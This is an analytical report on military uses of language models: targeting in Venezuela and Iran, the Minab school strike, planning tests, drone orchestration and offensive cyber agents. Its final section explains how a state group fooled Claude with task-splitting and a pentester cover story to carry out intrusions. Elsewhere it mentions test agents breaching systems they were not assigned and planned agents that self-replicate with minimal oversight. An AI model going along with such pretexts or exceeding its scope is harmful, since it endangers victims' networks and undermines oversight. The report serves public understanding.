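Claude was first reported to have been used in a combat operation in the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026), published by Small Wars Journal, summarises the Wall Street Journal's report. The mission reportedly included AI-enabled targeting that helped with the bombing of sites in Caracas, and the military accessed Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Anthropic said it could not comment on any specific operation, and the Defense Department declined to comment. These accounts do not include what staff asked Claude, what it answered or whether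 anyone acted on the answers.

Officials have spoken on the record about AI in general and about Maven in the campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said that AI tools could do in seconds work that once took hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when (reported by RTÉ). His spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster" (quoted in NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*, 2026). Stanley's account of Maven is more detailed than either of theirs.

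The claims about Claude come from anonymous sources. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (quoted in Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). Three people familiar with Maven told The Washington Post that the system was helping with real-time targeting and prioritizing targets. The Soufan Center thinks staff probably used Claude through Palantir's software in Iran, as in Venezuela, but notes that the details are not public. The strikes on Iran began hours after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in a dispute over contract terms.

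Several outlets have reported similar things, but many of them repeat the same few original stories, so their agreement is not strong confirmation. The claims also change in the retelling. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets, while a press notice from George Washington University, *Anthropic's Claude AI is Central to U.S. Military* (2026), says it helped the military strike 1,000. Nobody has published how many of the suggested targets were struck.

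### Eighty-six seconds a target

Central Command counted about 1,000 targets struck on the opening day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity (2026). A single team working around the clock and handling the first day's targets one after another would have had about 86 seconds for each. NDTV's figure of about 900 strikes in the first 12 hours gives 48 seconds per strike, although several missiles may hit one target. Over the 41 days to 9 April, the average was about 317 targets a day, or four and a half minutes each.

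These numbers measure how often a target was struck, not how long anyone spent reviewing one. Many teams can work at once, so a review can take longer than the time between strikes. If all the reviews had taken place that day at a steady rate, the average review would have lasted 86 seconds multiplied by the number of targets under review at any moment. With 50 under review at once, the average would have been about 72 minutes.

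Staff may also have prepared many of the targets before the war. Thirty analysts working ten hours a day for 20 days would have 6,000 hours, or six hours for each of 1,000 targets. The time spent on each target could still vary widely, because staff might have studied a missile base for years but added a launcher to the list on the morning of the strike.

Anonymous officials who described an internal Pentagon review to Bloomberg gave better evidence on the pace of preparation. They said that in earlier conflicts, staff could take hours to prepare proposed target lists and check that each target fitted the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped cut much of that work to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. This doesn't give a time per target, but it suggests that the early preparation was also hurried,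 which the 86-second figure alone can't show.

### The school at Minab

The review concerned a strike on the war's first day, when two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that, more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released formal findings. Bloomberg published its account of the unreleased inquiry in September, relying on officials familiar with it.

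By that account, the first error came long before the war. American databases listed the site as a military facility, which it had once been. Satellite images showed walls separating the school from the military compound by 2017, and a football pitch and children's play markings in 2018. An analyst noticed and recorded changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* (2026), staff looked at the building again in later years but did not correct the main record.

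The safeguards that might have caught the error failed or were missing. The order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets, and the Pentagon had cut the teams that assess risks to civilians. No one from those teams reviewed the Minab site. Some Central Command staff also relied too heavily on Maven, which they expected to flag old or conflicting intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. This looks like automation bias, except that the staff were relying on a check the software may never have been designed to perform. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

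AI was reportedly one of the causes of the Minab school strike, because people relied on it instead of carrying out a check. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express, 2026) notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. There is also no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. The reporting leaves unclear whether Claude handled the Minab file, and whether Maven put the school on a list, moved it up the list or only displayed it.

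Earlier reports had blamed people. In March, The New York Times described a preliminary finding that officers had created the strike coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to Futurism, officials called it human error regardless of what the inquiry into AI might find. Sources made the same point to Semafor that month, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The September account is compatible with this, because relying on software to catch outdated intelligence without testing whether it does is also a human error.

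A language model that can search many sources might have found the 2019 note, but only if someone had connected it to the system where the note was stored. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the function had already found some anomalies. If that is right, the check was technically feasible, and Minab was probably not the only target whose file needed it.

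In September, a United Nations-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack at Minab. The use of AI would not change the legal duty to verify a target.

### COA-GPT, the early research

Researchers can test whether a language model writes usable plans more easily than they can find out what one did in a secret operation. In an early test from the US Army Research Laboratory, Goecks and Waytowich (2024, *COA-GPT*) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a mission in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side.

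The model received excerpts from military doctrine, a description of the terrain and a list of every unit with its position. It then commanded each friendly unit either to advance towards a point, fighting anything on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. The units followed those commands until the battle ended. For each version of the system, Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans and simulated each ten times. Some versions received two rounds of human feedback, and the best version scored 3.4% below a human expert on average.

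The method supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that this closely matches expert humans. The feedback consisted of two fixed instructions. The first was for both aircraft units to engage the enemy aircraft. The second was to send only the scout unit to one of the bridges and split the remaining ground units into two groups to advance on the enemy's two artillery units. A person had therefore supplied some of the best tactics. Each version's 50 runs also used only five plans, and because the game is mostly deterministic, repeating a plan reveals little about how good the next one will be.

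The scoring probably also made the model look better than it was. The score rose by ten points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and fell by ten for each friendly unit lost, so a unit that crossed, destroyed one enemy unit and was lost still added a net ten points. COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods, including the human expert. Goecks and Waytowich think this may be because it couldn't change its orders during the battle, while the human could. The enemy followed fixed scripts, and the score did not account for civilians.

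The Army has kept developing COA-GPT and tried it in July 2026 at a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, with a map interface on which officers can draw their intentions. In *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the U.S. Army promises to cut planning from hours or days to seconds, but it still calls the software experimental and gives no results from the exercise.

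Brazil's air force has tried a more modest tool that answers pilots' questions about tactics. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), three fighter pilots rated answers from several language models on a scale of 1 to 5. Average scores ranged from 4 to 4.67 for answers about the advantages of flying in a pair or in a basic formation called the Fighting Wing. Every pilot gave every model a 3 for its answer about the Fighting Wing's weaknesses. Three pilots are too few to prove much, but the lower scores are a little worrying because a planner needs to know how a tactic can fail.

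### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The most prominent tests of planning software are the Air Force's DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments. Each lasts about two weeks. Software teams write tools for one part of the planning process, and military staff work on simulated problems with and without the tools. According to the Air Force, the tools in the first experiment, in April 2025, made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

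In DASH 2, held that July, six companies and one military team wrote software to choose the best available weapon for an identified target. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) states that the software was about as accurate as people. It also estimates that, in one case, changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

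Officials differ widely on how much faster the tools were than people. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, 2025). Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the tools had produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. By his figures, the machines finished 120 times sooner, or 400 times sooner per plan. The per-plan figure includes plans that would not work, and General Claude said that some of the tools' plans would not. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reported that the mistakes were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather.

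Reading 300 options per problem is impractical, since it would take 50 minutes at ten seconds each. The tools ranked their recommendations, so the most important figure is how often the top options were sound, but the published accounts do not include that figure.

DASH 3 followed in September 2025, with American, Canadian and British staff. The tools now had to write whole courses of action, for example for a long-range strike or for moving aircraft from a damaged base. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an article from the Air Force's own public affairs staff, reported that the tools took less than a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the standard.

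The comparison sets the best of seven tools against people in general. Henley does not give scores for the other six, define "viable", or say how many plans were graded or who graded them. The number of plans greatly affects the uncertainty. If 32 out of 33 plans passed, the 95% confidence interval for the tool's true success rate would run from about 85% to 99%. If 291 out of 300 passed, it would run from about 94% to 98%.

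Ohlund spoke openly about the experiment's conditions in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the staff under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The staff and the AI tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the staff forgot some of it while the best tools retained it. The company whose tool scored 97% had adjusted every spreadsheet beforehand and translated the written sections into a form its software could use. None of the tools was ready for operational use. Writing courses of action is also one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

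The simulation also had no weather, apart from effects such as airfield closures that organisers added by hand. DASH 3 was therefore a poor test of whether developers had fixed the kind of error General Claude described. Ohlund reported that his team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output), but the Air Force hasn't published the method used to look for them.

It is also uncertain how much of this evidence concerns language models. The Air Force mentions them as a source of possible hallucinations but has not named the companies or explained how each tool worked. Conventional optimisation software can also match weapons to targets and rank the results. DASH 3 supports the narrow claim that at least one tool, given carefully prepared data, can draft plans faster and with fewer errors than stressed staff facing unfamiliar problems.

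In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools in a larger experiment called MASH. The first recommended ways to deal with a target, the second chose weapons, and the third built a plan around them. If each tool were right 97% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right 91% of the time. At 70% each, that would fall to 34%. Captain Adam Sochia, a participant, said his team completed five or six tasks in the time it had needed for one a week earlier (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, 2026). Some of that gain may come from a week's practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was continuing and offered only "initial trends" (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). In its account of a later DASH, the Air Force again promises faster decisions but gives no figures for speed or errors (Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2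 with AI, Space Force integration*).

### Thunderforge and the move towards agents

Thunderforge is the clearest American plan to turn such aids into agents. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit awarded the prototype contract to Scale AI in March 2025. Anduril was to supply its Lattice software and Microsoft its language models. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the first users would be the commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

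Two months later Bob Stephenson, an official at Indo-Pacific Command, said the command was already using a language model to assess courses of action and was about to add Thunderforge in the second half of its Pacific Sentry exercise. He called language models "just a stepping stone to agentic warfare" in Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). His remarks are good evidence that staff were trying the technology in an exercise, but he gave no measure of whether it improved the plans.

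Scale AI describes a group of agents that act as digital staff officers, analysing separate parts of a problem and combining the results for human planners. Dan Tadross, an executive there, says the aim is to move the operator from "in the loop" to "on the loop". He is talking about planning, not firing weapons. The operator would judge the finished options instead of managing each step, so agents would make more of the choices that shape an attack without the operator following them. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, an excerpt from the magazine IEEE Spectrum, warns that a language model might present a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. A planner would probably catch that on a map, but would be less likely to notice that an agent had left out the only report that a barracks had become a school.

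## What have American tests of language models directing drones shown?

Language models have directed a small team of uncrewed vehicles through a strike on a test target at least once, in a US demonstration by the company Scout AI. The demonstration doesn't show how often the system would succeed. The Pentagon has been running a contest for similar software since January 2026 but has published no performance figures. The most complete trial counts therefore still come from the Irvine researchers, whose drones carried no weapons and faced no enemy.

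### The orchestrator challenge

Most military drones need at least one trained operator each, which limits how many a unit can use. On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group opened a contest for software that would let one person command many drones. The contest, called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge, offers up to $100 million in awards. Entrants' software must turn an order given by voice, text or touch into instructions for a group of vehicles in the air, on land and on water.

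DIU (2026) organised the contest in increasingly difficult rounds, called sprints. Only companies chosen before the first sprint could take part, and any that failed to complete a sprint would be eliminated. Successful companies could move straight to follow-on contracts. Companies had 12 days to apply and had to be ready to start testing within ten days of selection, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026).

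The military had been testing groups of drones for more than a decade. However, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026), one Navy event used about a dozen boats in very simple manoeuvres, and another relied on choreographed movements. The new software has to handle unscripted orders for vehicles from different makers.

The guidance to companies included sample orders such as "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" (a diagonal line). Another was to hold position, save battery and "wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The software must keep working when the radio link comes and goes, and may eventually have to run with no outside connection. Operators must see a realistic picture of which vehicles they can reach, to prevent "false assumptions of control".

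That requirement is harder to meet than it looks, because an operator's screen may show that an order to cancel an attack was sent even though a jammed drone never received it. The Irvine drones had a milder version of this problem, when "success" meant only that the autopilot had accepted a command. An orchestrator would need to show separately whether a vehicle has received an order and whether it has obeyed, and how old its last report is. A drone flying at 25 metres per second whose last report is 40 seconds old could be a kilometre from its position on the map.

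The contest has five phases, according to Manson's Bloomberg report, *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*. The first involves only software, and later ones use real vehicles. The work begins with coordinating movement, then adds "target-related awareness and sharing", and ends with "launch to termination". Bloomberg's stories don't define these phrases, but they probably mean that vehicles would first find possible targets and share information about them, and that the software would later manage a mission from take-off to the strike. A defence official said at the contest's launch that the work would affect the "lethality" of the systems, so its purpose is clearly offensive. The phases are a plan, and no public evidence shows how many the companies have reached.

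The Pentagon did show a swarm attack at about the same time. On 8 January, in an experiment called Swarm Forge, a leader drone and three expendable attack drones struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. The narrator of the official video said that the leader drone would identify what to hit. Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. The two accounts differ on who picked the targets. The coverage doesn't mention a language model, so the flight demonstrates swarming but provides little evidence about language-model agents.

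### Who entered, and for which part of the work

The Pentagon has not named the companies it selected. Most of what is known comes from Bloomberg, whose reporters spoke to unnamed people, read one of the submissions and saw records about Google's withdrawal.

| Entrant | Reported role | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Intuition, with Sierra Nevada Corporation, Noda AI and an OpenAI model | A complete system, with OpenAI's model translating orders | Selected |
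| Another defence technology company, also with an OpenAI model | Not described in detail | Selected |
| SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI | The entire project | Selected |
| Google | Turning spoken orders into digital instructions | Selected, then withdrew |
| Anthropic | Translating orders and coordinating a fleet | Not selected |

BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* adds Palantir to the companies that advanced.

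The Applied Intuition submission, dated 25 January, divides the work among four companies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, Applied Intuition would supply the interface and some of the digital commands, Noda AI would supply the software that controls the drones, and Sierra Nevada would integrate the parts. A diagram places OpenAI's software between the human operator and the machine, in a section labelled "Orchestrator".

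Two people familiar with the plan said that OpenAI's technology would only translate a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, connect to weapons or have authority over targets. An OpenAI spokesperson called the company's involvement cursory and said that two existing partners had chosen to include its open-source model in their bids. The spokesperson added that OpenAI would make sure any use followed its policies. That may be hard, because a contractor can run an open model on its own computers, where OpenAI can't see the orders the model receives.

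SpaceX and xAI, by contrast, were expected to work together on everything. Their owner, Elon Musk, signed a 2015 open letter warning of the dangers of autonomous weapons, and has argued for banning offensive ones that are beyond meaningful human control.

Google told the government on 11 February that it would not continue, a few weeks after submitting its proposal. Bloomberg Law's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The company's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. Neither explanation is evidence of whether Google's software worked.

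Anthropic applied to the drone swarm contest while arguing with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, from Bloomberg, reports that the company proposed using Claude to translate a commander's intent and coordinate the drones, without using AI for autonomous targeting or weapons decisions. It also wanted a joint research programme on developing and evaluating autonomous weapons safely. According to a person familiar with the proposal, Anthropic thought the work stayed within its ban on fully autonomous weapons because a human could still monitor the swarm and stop it.

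That reasoning depends on a working radio link, and the contest's guidance to companies was to expect links to fail. The proposal could have stayed within Anthropic's limit if each drone stopped its attack whenever it lost the link, but Bloomberg did not report such a rule. Bloomberg could not establish why the Pentagon rejected the proposal.

### Can translation be kept apart from tasking?

According to the Los Angeles Times, some defence officials also thought it important to restrict generative AI to translation and keep it from controlling the drones' behaviour. How well such a limit works depends on how much the order being translated leaves unspecified.

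The Pentagon's example order, "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east", is mostly unambiguous (USVs are uncrewed boats). Once the software knows which boats the commander means, ordinary code can check the translation by comparing each boat's new destination with its current position. Shorter orders can be harder to interpret, since "left", The Next Web's example, might mean the speaker's left or the drone's.

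If a commander says, "Send the five drones to watch the two boats," each drone can go to either boat, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments. Two of those leave one boat unwatched, so the order permits 30, and some part of the system has to choose one. That choice is tasking, even if the software's designers call it translation. With twelve drones and three boats, the same kind of order permits 519,156 assignments.

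In the Applied Intuition bid, Noda's software would presumably make that choice. The limit would then apply to OpenAI's model but not to what the whole system decides. The published description doesn't show whether Noda's software includes its own language model.

A model that translates a conditional order helps determine what the drones will react to, even if it never detects a target or controls a weapon. To translate "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo", the software must define "threat" as something a sensor can check. That could mean any moving vehicle, any vehicle with a visible weapon, or any vehicle that doesn't broadcast a friendly signal. A fishing boat would count as a threat under the first and third definitions but not the second. The sample order also doesn't specify what the drones should do once a threat has crossed the line.

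Engineers could restrict the model fairly strictly to translating orders. They could give it a fixed list of commands, let it fill in only vehicles, places and limits that the commander had named, and withhold the camera feeds. If an order left a choice open, the model would have to ask. A tester could then give it a few hundred ambiguous orders and count how often it guessed instead of asking.

However, the contest exists partly to avoid those questions. Breaking Defense describes the hard part as adapting a plan to new information without freezing and asking the human for new instructions. A commander under fire will not want to settle 30 possible assignments by voice. Most of those choices won't matter, but someone has to mark in advance the ones that do, above all any that affect who gets attacked. Without such a list, the promise to "only translate" is too vague to test.

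### What the Pentagon has published so far

The challenge was meant to last six months. Google had gone through selection by 11 February, so the work should have ended around August. On 19 November, the Department of War announced that it had advanced the programme and would publish the results when the challenge ended (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). The announcement did not include a new end date.

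The ExecutiveGov article *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* describes live testing in which evaluators considered whether each entry reduced the operator's workload and could work with different vehicles. The Pentagon therefore probably has measurements, but it has released none of the important ones. It hasn't said what share of spoken orders the software translated correctly, how often it guessed instead of asking for clarification, how many vehicles one person could supervise, or what happened when the link failed. It also hasn't said how many companies remain or whether any test has involved finding or attacking a target.

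An operator may find eight drones easy to supervise because the software is good, or because they have stopped checking what it does. The evaluators could not tell which from a workload figure alone. They would have to compare the same operators with and without the software and count the mistakes the operators missed, as well as measure the time and effort saved.

Some contest results are public. In Drone Dominance, a separate Pentagon competition for cheap drones, a public leaderboard ranks the companies while the contest is still running. Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (2026) reports that the rankings determine how many drones the department buys, with 14,000 ordered from one leader and 8,000 from the other. The rankings identify the companies and show which did better, though they don't give failure rates.

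The programme's organisation is changing faster than its results are being published. A senior official of Project Agincourt, an interim effort to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command, now speaks for the orchestrator programme. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the project's leaders had set deadlines for establishing the command. It is due to become operational by 1 October 2027.

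The Pentagon's office for unmanned systems supplied Central Command with more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and over 100 uncrewed vessels in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026). These deliveries don't show that language models direct any of the vehicles, but they explain why commanders might want an orchestrator soon, perhaps before anyone outside the Pentagon can judge how reliable it is.

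### Scout AI's Fury demonstration

Scout AI, a California company founded in 2024, has shown more of its system in public than any known entrant in the Pentagon's challenge. On 18 February 2026 it released a video of its Fury Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator directing a ground vehicle and several drones in central California. The product's name resembles the challenge's. Colby Adcock, the chief executive, has said that the company was competing for a contract to control a swarm, but he did not identify the contest in the published account.

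In the sequence Scout AI (2026) describes, a commander enters an objective, and Fury writes a plan and submits it for approval. Fury then gives each vehicle its task in ordinary language, tracks progress through video and position data, and changes the plan when the situation changes. When one drone identifies the target vehicle, Fury redirects the others and arranges the next steps. Finally, it assesses the damage.

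Fury also reads each vehicle's technical documentation and writes commands in the format that vehicle accepts, without changing the vehicle's flight or driving software. If this works reliably, a unit could add a new type of drone without waiting for engineers to write code for it. The approach also introduces a new source of error, because a model that misreads the manual on how a vehicle measures height may repeat the mistake in every command to that vehicle.

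Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, describes the strike in more detail, drawing partly on reporting by Wired. A large model planned the mission and delegated it to models about a tenth of its size on the ground vehicle and the drones. The ground vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, and one of them destroyed an unarmed truck with an explosive charge. Jacobs reports that no human intervened in real time.

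Scout AI, however, describes a human operator "in the loop for supervision". The accounts are compatible if the commander approved the plan at the start and then watched, which would put the commander "on the loop". The commander also picked the target if the plan specified a particular truck at a known place, which the drones then had to find. If the plan was to destroy any truck of a certain type, the drones chose the target themselves. If the test area contained only one truck, the video would not show which kind of plan the commander had approved.

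The demonstration shows that the parts can work together on real vehicles, which is an achievement. It provides very little evidence of reliability, because neither account gives the number of attempts. A system that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and a company can film all ten and show the best. Even if the strike worked on the first try, one success would be weak evidence. Being 95% confident that the true success rate is at least 95% would require 59 successes in a row, assuming independent trials under the same conditions.

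The published accounts leave other gaps as well:

| Not reported | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Decoys and similar vehicles | A drone that attacks any truck would have passed a test with only one truck |
| Jamming | The company promises that Fury works with poor communications, but a person may then be unable to cancel |
| Civilians | A driver could return to the truck after the commander has approved the plan |
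| Abort tests | A cancel command is useful only if every drone obeys it in time, including one already diving |
| Preparation | Engineers may have adjusted the models to this site and this truck |
| Accuracy of the damage assessment | An agent that mistakes a hit for a miss may attack again |

Some of these tests would be cheap. Scout AI could park three similar trucks together, name one as the target and repeat the mission 50 times, moving the trucks between runs and cancelling some of the attacks at different moments. The drones wouldn't need explosives. The results would show how reliably the system picks the right truck and obeys a cancellation, which another video of a burning truck would not.

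The company estimated that Fury needed at least another year of development, and its technology chief, Collin Otis, said the software is designed to follow rules of engagement. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who teaches at the University of Pennsylvania, told reporters that the United States needs such work to stay competitive but that it is difficult to verify that the models behave reliably. GovConWire later put the company's defence contracts at $11 million and said the strike demonstration had "validated" its technology, though a single demonstration is not enough to show that.

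In mid-October 2026, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, sent four autonomous ground robots across a range at Fort Knox, Kentucky, to search for enemy forces. They detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats as a team, but a human operator "has to approve any type of engagement", according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. It is unclear whether the robots used language models, so the test can't count as evidence about them. But its approval rule lets a person consider what the robots have found before each engagement, whereas Fury's commander approved a plan before the drones had located the truck.

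## What is known about language-model agents in military hacking?

Hacking offers the clearest public record of language-model agents acting on assigned objectives against real opponents. In 2025 and 2026 Anthropic and Microsoft reported that state-linked groups had used agents to break into foreign networks, mainly to spy and steal. The evidence about the United States consists of contracts, programme documents and officials' remarks, none of which describes an agent attacking an enemy network.

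### Why a network suits an agent better than a battlefield

A language model can act on a computer network by writing commands, whereas a drone needs conventional flight software to turn the model's words into motion. The computer's reply is also text and often arrives within seconds, so the agent can read an error message and try something else. A model's slowness also matters less than on a drone, because a server stays at the same address while the model works out its next step.

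Hacking agents can also be useful with a failure rate that would make a drone useless. If each attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, and attempts were independent, 3,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. An operator can run dozens of copies of an agent without buying any vehicles. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian APT28's LameHug, a Pilot for Future AI Cyber-Attacks* includes the argument that agents remove "human attention bottlenecks", so that one operator can direct work against many targets and attend only to strategy.

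However, limits are harder to set on a network. The closest equivalent to the geofence in Ramos Silva and Burke's drone trials is a list of permitted addresses, but nobody can write a complete list for an agent whose job is to find machines the attacker doesn't yet know about. Some of those machines may belong to civilians.

### ECHOTRIBBLE

The most ambitious publicly known American plan is ECHOTRIBBLE, a programme of US Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and hacks military targets. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes the programme, based on documents that the Army circulated to possible contractors and The Intercept obtained. The Army wants agents "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" that can identify and neutralise targets.

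A question-and-answer document for contractors describes the programme's main purpose as offensive, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). The document defines neutralising a target as disabling it, temporarily or permanently, or deleting it from the system. In a scenario shown to companies in June 2026, someone loads the agent onto a laptop. The agent then finds other devices on the same network by itself and runs copies of itself on them. The agents erase themselves when they finish, ideally before the victim notices.

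According to the project page, the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight". Operators can set triggers in advance that determine what the agent attacks and where. Published accounts of the documents do not mention a person approving individual attacks.

How much a person decides would then depend on the trigger. An operator who names one server has picked the target, but one who sets the trigger as any machine running a certain program has picked only a type of target, as the Harpy's operators did with radars, and the agent picks the machine. The agent would be difficult to stop in both cases, because the Army wants agents that send back as little as possible and can work on networks with no outside connection, where a cancellation might never reach them.

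All of this is still planned, and no public evidence shows that a working tool exists. The Army asked companies for proposals in July and received 65. It narrowed them to five around the time of an assessment on 6–8 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*. One secondary account, KultureGeek's *ECHOTRIBBLE*, reports that the Army selected one candidate on 8 October for a future contract.

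Critics worry about the systems an agent passes through as much as the one it is sent to attack. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, asked whether an agent might go through an American water utility because an enemy had hidden its equipment there, and take the utility down too. The worry has some basis, since agents under test have already broken into systems that nobody told them to attack.

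### The Army's reply, and its other agents

Army Cyber Command did not respond to The Intercept's questions, including one about how it would keep the agents from causing unintended damage. A week earlier, its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, had spoken about the agents the command already uses. They work on securing, defending and attacking networks, and "all work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop", he said in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). His statement describes current practice and does not commit the command to the same safeguard for ECHOTRIBBLE.

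US Army Cyber Command intends to loosen its limits on AI agents. A governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised, according to Ceder (2026) in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*. In The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, Eubank asked "how do we incrementally reduce the guardrails over time?" He also said that so far none of the agents had strayed, but the command has published no test results that would let outsiders judge.

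One of his figures shows why commanders will want less checking. He said an agent completed work in two days that had taken a support officer six months. Six months is about 125 working days, so even if a person could check the work in a tenth of that time, the check would take more than 12 working days, about six times as long as the agent took to do the work.

US Cyber Command, which directs hacking operations for the whole American military, has set a firmer limit. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said "we would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool" in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). The command was testing several levels of oversight at the time. His statement would still permit an agent that attacks unless a person stops it.

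Cyber Command's best-known supplier of such tools is Twenty, a company founded in 2024. Bloomberg's *US Military Hackers Go on Offense With Help From Cyber Startup* (2025) reported contracts worth up to $12.6 million to help military hackers automate break-ins. *The Pentagon is spending millions of dollars on AI Hackers* (Griffin, 2026) cites federal records that name Cyber Command as the customer and list a further $240,000 from the Navy. In a press release, Twenty (2025) described "agentic, end-to-end systems" for entire offensive operations. In Axios's *Cyber warfare startup Twenty is now worth $1 billion* (2026), Twenty's chief executive said he wanted to "industrialize cyber warfare" but declined to give details of the company's military contracts. The contracts are evidence of demand for agents, but not of what the military has received or used.

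### GTG-1002: a Chinese campaign in 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the fullest account of how people and agents divided the work in a real operation. In September 2025, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of intrusions succeeded. Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks* reports as many as four, which would be about 13% of the targets.

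The group's software broke each operation into small technical jobs and handed them to separate copies of Claude. The operators told the model they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences, and each job looked legitimate by itself. Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

People were in the loop for a few decisions. They picked the target organisations, approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, authorised access to especially sensitive systems and decided which data to take. Between those decisions, people were mostly absent, and agents chose which machines and accounts to pursue.

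Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. The company inferred this from the speed, volume and pattern of activity, and it doesn't define a unit of work. The percentage depends on the unit, because an operator who approves one break-in makes one decision while the agents send thousands of requests. In two worked examples, the agents ran for hours and the operators spent between 2 and 20 minutes. That puts the human share of the time between 1% and 14%, although no break-in was supposed to start without the operators' approval.

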